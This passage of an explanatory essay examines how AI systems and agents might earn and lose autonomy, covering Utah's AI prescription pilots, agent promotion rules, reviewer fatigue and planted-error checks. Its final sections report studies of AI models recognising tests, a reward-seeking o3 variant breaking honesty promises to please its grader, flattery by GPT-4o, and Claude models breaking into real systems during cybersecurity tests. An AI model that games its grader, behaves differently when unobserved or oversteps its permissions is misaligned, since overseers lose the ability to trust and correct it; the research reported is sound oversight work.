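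The fall from 99.2% to 91% means that the study was poor evidence for the pilot, not that the AI got worse or that the first figure was wrong. Not every disagreement is an error by the AI, either. Experts who reviewed the urgent-care cases where the diagnoses differed preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36% of them.

In deciding whether a system may act alone, the severity of its disagreements with physicians matters at least as much as their number. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analyzed the cases where its system and the physicians differed, and rated the risk in each between none and "minor-to-moderate." Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible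 weaknesses, though the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

These results are encouraging, but a physician approved every prescription in this period, and Doctronic supplied most of the evidence. Its own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the company rated the risk of its own disagreements. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, including outside checks of Doctronic's reported data. It is unclear what the evaluators found.

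### What the doctors objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on April 20 to recommend suspending the program immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a physician has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check that the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this review "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years."

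The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and they invited the board to help review the data.

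The reply is convincing about the first phase if the reviewers have enough information to catch mistakes, but it is less convincing about what comes next. The board objected to renewals without a physician's judgment, and the purpose of the pilot is to find out whether such renewals can be safe. The state said the AI must show "consistent safety" before moving on, but it didn't say what rate of agreement or number of serious errors would meet that standard.

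Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried the story, reported that the state had removed several drugs from the list in response to safety concerns. Those named in the office's FAQ are flecainide, used for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

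Smith's example suggests that adding reviewers may not be the best remedy, because a second physician reading the same incomplete history would also miss the ulcer. The patient's medical record could reveal it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the record a condition of the pilot. The state's later slides list better record requirements among the changes it made.

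The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June. It accepted that AI could reduce paperwork, but urged the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. It argued that agreement rates are not enough "standing alone", and that evaluators should also look for medical problems the AI missed, medication errors, and worse results for particular groups of patients. The college also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too readily. A physician who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may stop reading new ones carefully.

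If that happens, the rate of agreement will rise without any improvement in the AI. The office could test for it by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and seeing whether reviewers reject them. The original agreement doesn't provide for this test, but running it would take little effort and put no patient at risk, as long as someone removed the false recommendations before they reached a pharmacy.

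Critics had already won some changes. In March, Mello (2026) complained in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch, and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state published results two months later and then began the evaluation. The state also lists Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, as a member of its advisory group on AI in healthcare.

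Mello raised another problem that a gate based on agreement cannot detect. Physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may then notice something unrelated to the drug. An AI could make the right decision about every renewal and still leave some patients worse off because nobody has examined them for a year. The pilot agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. Checking whether the limit is low enough would require following patients' health over time, but early in the pilot the state had postponed measuring such outcomes until later phases.

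Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension because human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous." This is true, but the objection applies to staged autonomy in general. If physicians had to approve every renewal forever, the AI would save them some typing but do little for patients in the many Utah counties short of doctors.

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The five people overseeing the program at the time were AI specialists, and none was a doctor. About seven months after the pilot launched, Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it. A slow first phase is a good sign if the office was holding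 Doctronic back until it had better evidence. But it could also mean that few patients had used the service, or that few of the drug groups had reached 250 prescriptions.

### A second pilot, for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's system can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and other skin treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterward for patients up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

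The office's FAQ describes a stricter process for pilots of this type. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time "across hundreds of cases", and only if the AI hasn't missed any hard stops. A hard stop is a fact about the patient, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18, that requires the system to block the request or hand it to a person. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month.

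The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since one gives 100 patients and the other hundreds of cases. The office's description also covers a physical therapy company, so it may be a general template that Nolla's terms modify. The number of physicians matters because, if two have to approve each prescription separately, the state will learn from the start how often physicians disagree with each other. It needs to know this before it can interpret the AI's score.

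The 95% minimum is lower than Legion's 98%, even though the office regards starting a treatment as a greater responsibility than renewing one. The lower minimum may be reasonable, because a mistaken acne cream is unlikely to do lasting harm, and physicians probably differ more about which cream to choose than about whether to continue an antidepressant that works. The rule on hard stops is strict where an error could be serious, since one missed pregnancy would keep the system from advancing. But few pregnant patients may apply, so 100 patients could easily include none, and the system could then pass without being tested on pregnancy. Testing it on invented patients who should trigger each hard stop would be a better check, and the office says that independent auditors stress-test these safeguards.

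The newer pilots also have a clearer rule for returning to full physician review. A company has to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. This pauses the automated service and returns every decision to physicians. Doctronic's original agreement lets the office cancel the pilot at any time for any reason, but no particular event automatically restores full review. An automatic pause is probably safer, because officials who have publicly supported a pilot may hesitate to end it over one incident.

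The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, also lets office-vetted auditors check the company's statistics using de-identified patient data. Doctronic's original agreement did not. The office seems to have learned from the first pilot, although it approved the second before showing that the first system could work safely without advance review.

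### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it with nobody at the wheel, and deploying it to the public. A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Regulators therefore decide whether a company moves up a stage, although they rely heavily on information from the company.

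A safety driver, like a surgical proctor, can take over before a mistake does any harm, so a car's clean record may be partly due to the driver. California recognized this early and required companies to report disengagements, which include times when the driver had to take control for safety. The disengagement rate is roughly equivalent to a correction rate, but companies could lower it by testing on easier roads.

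The department has also returned a company to supervised testing. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers.

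## How could a software agent earn independence, and lose it?

An agent could earn independence one skill at a time, by producing work that reviewers rarely have to correct, and lose it when corrections become frequent again. Researchers and companies have proposed several such rules, but there is little evidence so far that they work. Users of coding agents don't seem to follow any such rule, and many give the agent more freedom as they get used to it.

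### Five levels and a certificate

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them |
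| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

The levels are only loosely related to how closely anyone checks the work. In Utah's first stage, a physician approves every prescription before Doctronic's system sends it. That system would probably count as level 4, and so would a coding agent that asks its user only before deleting something.

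Feng and colleagues also propose an "autonomy certificate", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would cover only a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent acts at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

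Such a certificate would be little evidence of how well the agent performs. A level 3 certificate would confirm that an agent consults its user, much as a hospital might confirm that a surgeon always operates with a proctor present. To find an agent's level, the certifier could use what Feng and colleagues call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a tester starts approving or rejecting its actions, then offers advice, and keeps increasing the help until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level is based on the least help it needs to get there.

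This is closer to what a hospital wants to know about a surgeon, but the procedure doesn't show why an agent fails the solo round. The agent may lack the skill, or its developer may have told it to wait for approval.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, adopts the same five levels. It also records whether one approval covers all later actions and whether the user can withdraw an approval.

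### Ability and permission

Hospitals separate ability from permission, so a surgeon may be able to do an operation and still lack the privileges to do it at a given hospital. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI agents at ExxonMobil, their employer. They give each system one rating for what it can do and another for what it may do, and the first caps the second. If the risk at one level of permission is unacceptable, reviewers consider a lower level. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company should redesign the system before using it.

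ExxonMobil gives two of its systems one level less autonomy than they could handle. The first finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and starts jobs to fill them. It could do all this unsupervised, but a person must approve consequential actions because a badly chosen job can corrupt data that other systems rely on. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it is only allowed to give advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against a known answer and a company can't undo a bad choice of equipment once it is down a well.

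These reasons concern the consequences of errors more than their frequency. A long clean record would make the second system more trustworthy, but a mistake in a well would still be irreversible. Any rule that promotes agents for making few errors therefore needs a limit on how far they can rise, set on grounds other than error rate. Zheng and colleagues expect some tasks to move up a level as tools for checking the systems' work improve, but they give no measure of when that would be justified.

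### One promotion rule, step by step

Weber and Taneja, who also wrote the rule discussed earlier that frees an agent after an unbroken run of approvals, do propose a measure in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). Their framework keeps a separate record for each of an agent's skills, so an agent could book meetings freely while a person still approved every contract it drafted.

The agent goes through four stages for each skill. At first it only observes people at work. It then produces practice drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the third stage, its drafts are meant for real use, and a person approves each one before it has any effect outside the system. In the last stage, the agent acts without approval while the system monitors it. A person's authorization is enough to move the agent out of the observation stage, but later promotions have stricter conditions.

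The main measure is the correction rate, calculated over a window of consecutive outputs. Promotion requires:

- a lower correction rate than three windows earlier;
- a correction rate at or below a set limit;
- if the company has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of outputs that score above a threshold;
- a recorded authorization from a person.

The following example uses invented numbers. An agent drafts replies to refund requests, and a supervisor approves each one. The window is 50 replies and the limit is 4%. At least 90% of the replies must score 0.8 or more on the automatic scorer.

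| Window | Replies corrected | Correction rate | Lower than three windows earlier? | At or below 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18% | No earlier window | No |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | No earlier window | No |
| 3 | 2 | 4% | No earlier window | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 6% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 2 | 4% | Yes | Yes |

In the fifth window, 46 of the 50 replies (92%) also score 0.8 or more, so the agent qualifies after 250 replies. It still can't send anything by itself until the supervisor authorizes the promotion.

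Suppose the company has set the limit for demotion at 10%, and 6 replies in a window of 50 need correcting, a rate of 12%. The system immediately and automatically returns the agent to the approval stage. It would do the same if the incoming requests became too unlike those the agent had handled before. To regain its independence, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, and a person has to authorize the promotion again.

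The rule is clear enough for a company to adopt, but an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never qualify, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. Small windows also leave a lot to luck. An agent that needs correcting on 10% of its replies has about an 11% chance of needing two or fewer corrections in a window of 50, and it gets another try with every window.

Demotion is a bigger problem because once the agent sends its own replies, a supervisor who checks only exceptions will miss many of its mistakes. The correction rate will then probably fall even if the replies get no better. The company would have to keep reviewing a random sample, as Utah plans to do in its last stage, or rely on the automatic scorer.

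The evidence for the framework is thin. Weber and Taneja tested their own company's system, which is built on the framework. They used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, drawn from one collection of professional material. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after the system turned the material into guidance on the professional's methods and style. It fell to 0.93 when the questions moved to a new topic, and recovered when the system switched to another way of producing answers. They fairly describe the pilot as an illustration, but it doesn't illustrate the promotion rule, because they didn't report promoting an agent and checking how it did afterward.

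Other proposals also make promotion slow and demotion fast. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, starts every agent at the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in tests. To move up, the agent must keep its score above the promotion threshold throughout a window of 50 actions. If its safety score drops below a minimum, it is demoted immediately, even if its accuracy and efficiency scores are high. But AWS gives the agent one overall score, so an agent could earn the right to delete accounts mostly by looking things up correctly. Keeping a separate record for each skill avoids this.

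*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, lets any team member demote an agent without asking permission. It also calls for demotion when the team no longer has enough capacity to check the agent's work. The other two rules lack this trigger, which is sensible because a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers are missing errors.

### When the reviewer stops looking

A correction rate, like Utah's agreement rate, can improve just because the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend "periodic seeded checks", which are planted errors like those Utah could use to test its physicians. They don't explain how to run the checks.

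The correction rate is roughly the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its replies. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of them will correct 9% of the replies. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only 20%, the correction rate falls to 2%. The agent in the earlier example would then meet the 4% limit without having improved.

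The company can estimate what share of errors the reviewer catches by planting some. Suppose it slips 20 faulty replies into the queue and the reviewer catches 8, or 40%. If the reviewer corrects 4% of the real replies, that suggests about 10% of them are faulty (4% divided by 0.4).

This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 6% and 21%. The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are too obvious, the estimate will make the reviewer seem more careful than is true. But even a rough estimate can reveal that a reviewer catches almost nothing, which is enough reason not to promote an agent based on that reviewer's checks.

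Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before running a command or changing a file. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

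Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers also became less attentive with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands later, since the stakes were just as low at the start. At that later rate, 19 out of 20 dangerous commands would get through, and a promotion rule would count them all as successes.

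People who supervise agents may face problems besides boredom. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on an automated check. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

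People with standing rules saw about 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action. This suggests that fatigue isn't the whole problem. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and they then tended to say yes: a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan compared the three designs as a whole and can't say which feature was responsible.

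A company can also monitor reviewers without planting errors. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which is about agents that do repetitive work, proposes recording how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject a promotion and how often they open the evidence. This takes little effort, but the figures are hard to interpret. An expert may decide quickly because the case is easy, and a reviewer who wants to look diligent can open the evidence without reading it. Planted errors are a better test because they measure whether the reviewer notices mistakes.

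AWS also plants test cases, but for a different purpose. It mixes a few invented tasks into the agent's normal work to see whether the agent handles them correctly. A company could sensibly use both kinds of test case, because neither can replace the other.

### Permission that lapses

Under most of these rules, an agent keeps its independence until something goes wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that can withdraw permission before anything goes wrong, if the evidence supporting that permission no longer applies.

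The system links each permission to the evidence that justified it. Evidence counts only while it is still valid and the agent is working in conditions like those in which the evidence was collected. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone. If the market becomes chaotic, the test results are weak evidence of how the agent will now behave, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system could then lower the amounts the agent may trade, require a person's approval or restrict the agent to recommendations. If conditions return to normal, the system can restore the agent's permission, but never beyond a ceiling set by the person responsible.

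Permission can also lapse after an action is approved but before it takes effect. In Shajari's example, an agent gets approval for an order under version 41 of its permissions. While the order is queued, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which creates version 42. The software that guards the connection to the broker then rejects the order because its approval is out of date, and the agent has to apply again.

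Some hospitals already have a simpler rule, under which surgeons' permissions lapse if they use the robot too rarely. A closer equivalent would be a permission that depends on the patient. If Harrison had cleared Bildsten only for thin patients, Bildsten's permission would not have covered Taylor.

Weber and Taneja's rule responds to unfamiliar requests, but otherwise it takes effect only after corrections accumulate. That delay is acceptable for refund replies but much less so for large trades. The drawback of Shajari's approach is that someone has to list in advance the conditions the evidence depends on. If nobody lists market volatility, a volatile market won't trigger anything. If the list is too long, the agent will keep losing its permissions over trivial changes, and its owners may well start waiving the rules.

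Shajari tested the system only on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, where it rejected outdated orders, reduced permissions, and restored them as intended. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses in a real market.

### Do users of coding agents apply a gate or follow a habit?

Coding agents provide the best evidence of how people extend autonomy in practice, because millions of sessions leave a record. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. The user could turn this off at any time without passing a test or asking anyone else.

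Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but the number of interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. A user who no longer approves each step can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise even if the user were paying less attention overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in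 another 7% because they had enough help to continue alone.

The comparison between new and experienced users also has limits. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the results came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more inclined to trust the agent from the start, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it.

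*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 interviews with software practitioners and a survey of 115. About 32% of those surveyed said they supervised an agent less after it had performed reliably. That resembles a gate, although nobody seems to have set a standard for "reliably". About 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another described giving up on reading the code when a deadline was three hours away.

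These are self-reports, and they may be flattering. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Anthropic reports that real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may be more willing to think about one substantial decision than about the fiftieth small one. They may also reject plans over matters of taste, which would make the two figures hard to compare.

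Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants. The same warning applies to rules for promoting an agent to greater independence. If a system learned from a user's approvals which actions it could take without asking, it might mostly learn which requests the user was too tired to read.

For most coding work the habit may do little damage, because a programmer who can restore yesterday's version of a file can be less careful than a surgeon. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents built on its models. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the estimate relies on an AI model's classification of each one.

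In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, an automated check allows the agent to take actions that seem safe and blocks those that seem risky. By then, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks switched off, so the new default adds protection for those users. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

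Both the old arrangement and the new one lack most features of a gate. Under the old one, users who wanted the work done faster decided when to relax supervision, and they relaxed it for all of the agent's skills at once. A hospital would not let a surgeon's proctor leave because the surgeon had begun to seem familiar. Under the new one, the agent starts with independence and doesn't have to earn it from each user. Anthropic did at least base that decision on tests in which the automated check had to catch planted dangers, which most human reviewers don't have to do.

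Anthropic argued in February that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer. Its later experiment supports the argument. It would be better to require that the reviewer, whether a person or a program, regularly catches a set share of planted errors.

Auto mode does include a form of demotion. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who hasn't been clicking through requests all day may be more alert, but in the experiment even testers early in their sessions missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

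## Where does the comparison between a surgeon and an AI agent break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly because a good record is weaker evidence of how an AI agent will perform than of how a surgeon will. A surgeon approved to operate alone is one person, and she will be much the same surgeon next month. An approved AI agent may run as thousands of copies, an update can change all of them overnight, and the agent may behave differently once nobody is checking. More supervised cases can make up for some of these differences, but others call for a different kind of evidence. A clean record is also very weak evidence that the agent will hold up against someone who is trying to trick it.

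### One sign-off for every copy

A hospital's mistake in clearing a surgeon affects only her patients, but a company that clears an agent clears every copy of it, so any flaw the reviewers missed will recur wherever the same situation comes up.

Suppose that 1,000 surgeons each have a 1% chance of a dangerous habit that their proctors missed. About ten of them will have it. If an AI agent has a 1% chance of an equally dangerous flaw and runs as 1,000 copies, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but hospitals could cope with ten bad surgeons much more easily than with 1,000 identical failures in the same week. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the same concern in finance, where agents that each look acceptable could together exceed the risk a firm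 can tolerate.

Different products also run on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one company's models could affect every product that uses them. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found that it flattered users and even reinforced their delusions.

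Trout and colleagues point out that most developers keep a backup model from another provider. This helps when a model stops responding, but less when it gives a wrong answer, because the developer then has no signal to switch. The backup may also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random.

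Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than 33% of the time too. But the more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers can overstate how different their models are. Shared errors also make it risky to have one AI model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

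The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is still little evidence of such shared failures among agents already in use. Even so, a company should require more reviewed actions before clearing an agent than a hospital would require operations from one surgeon, because one approval covers much more work. The company can pool the records of all the copies. Thirty reviewed actions from each of 1,000 copies make 30,000, enough to test for a failure rate of one in 10,000 if the tasks vary enough. Reviewing more actions makes a hidden flaw less likely, and releasing only a few copies at first would limit the damage if there is one.

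### An update can replace the trainee

A surgeon's skills change slowly, but a vendor can change the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name, so the agent's supervised record may have been earned by a different model.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, for example, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared their results from October 2025 with another researcher's from August. Both tests used the same 14 opening messages and the same API. Harmful behavior, such as encouraging a delusion, outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

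Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and different people ran the two tests. But ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same two months, so the difference probably came from the model. OpenAI's name for the connection also ended in "latest", which doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same. A company that wants its agent's record to remain valid should ask for a fixed version.

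Smaller changes can come and go within days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots daily. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers. These were political judgments rather than work tasks, so the shift wasn't necessarily a decline. But a customer who had tested Opus 5 a week earlier would have had no warning.

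Ordinary retesting can also miss a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers to safety questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an agent could pass its tests under one setting and then work under another.

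Kaplan studied only two small models and changed them on purpose, so the results don't show how often ordinary updates do this. The method is still useful. The tester first asks an unchanged model the same questions twice, to see how much its answers vary by chance, and then asks them again after the update. The tester should also score each kind of behavior separately, because in this experiment a single overall score would not have shown the change.

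A newer version may also be more capable without being much more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on every task. One of its measures, outcome consistency, gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on each task, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. An agent that gets the same result in all five attempts scores 1, whether it succeeds or fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

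Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which includes consistency and things like coping with reworded instructions, improved only a little in two years, although accuracy rose a lot. The study used only two sets of tasks, and vendors have since released stronger models. Still, the results suggest that a company shouldn't carry over an agent's permissions to a new version just because that version scores higher on a benchmark.

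After an update, an agent's earlier record is not enough by itself to justify letting it work unsupervised. Starting again from zero would be safest, but it is impractical if the vendor changes the model every month. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests with the settings the agent will use, then review all its real work for a while.

### When the agent can tell that it is a test

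Surgeons always know when a proctor is watching, and they presumably take more care. But a surgeon can't fake skill she doesn't have, so a proctored operation still shows roughly what she can do at her best. She also has reasons to be careful after the proctor leaves, because she still has a patient to look after and a reputation to lose. It is less clear what would keep an agent's behavior the same once supervision ends.

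AI models are already good at recognizing when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 tests and 333 records of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors, so current models may well do better still.

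This measures what models can recognize when asked, but they may not think about it otherwise. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. Models can recognize a test without mentioning it, so such counts give only a minimum. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the same point. The counts also vary a lot. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

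Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. Kaplan cites another in which models' remarks about being tested made little difference to what they did. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model because it seemed to recognize its tests.

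The more worrying possibility is that training teaches a model to please whoever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model is hard to spot because it behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what the developer wants.

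The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies tasks that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

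| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so they aren't the o3 that customers used. The trend was also weaker on some other tasks. The method is imperfect too, since some models recognized the setup as a test, and one concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

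If an agent is reward-seeking, no number of clean reviewed cases can show how it will behave without review. A hospital has a milder version of this problem with a surgeon who is careful only in front of the proctor, but it can't hide the proctor. A company can supervise an agent less visibly, by giving it real work that needn't look like a test and checking a random sample afterward, with no sign of which actions it will check. The resulting record is much better evidence than one from a stage where the agent knows that a person approves every step.

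### When the agent thinks the real world is a test

A surgeon who moves from chicken tissue to a human patient knows that the patient is real, but an agent may have to work out from text whether it is in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. One recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Another eventually realized its mistake and stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed that moment.

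Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehavior this serious in its tests before release. The company then built a simulation of the worst incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model in that incident, did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The older Opus 4.6 did so in only 21%, so newer models aren't always safer.

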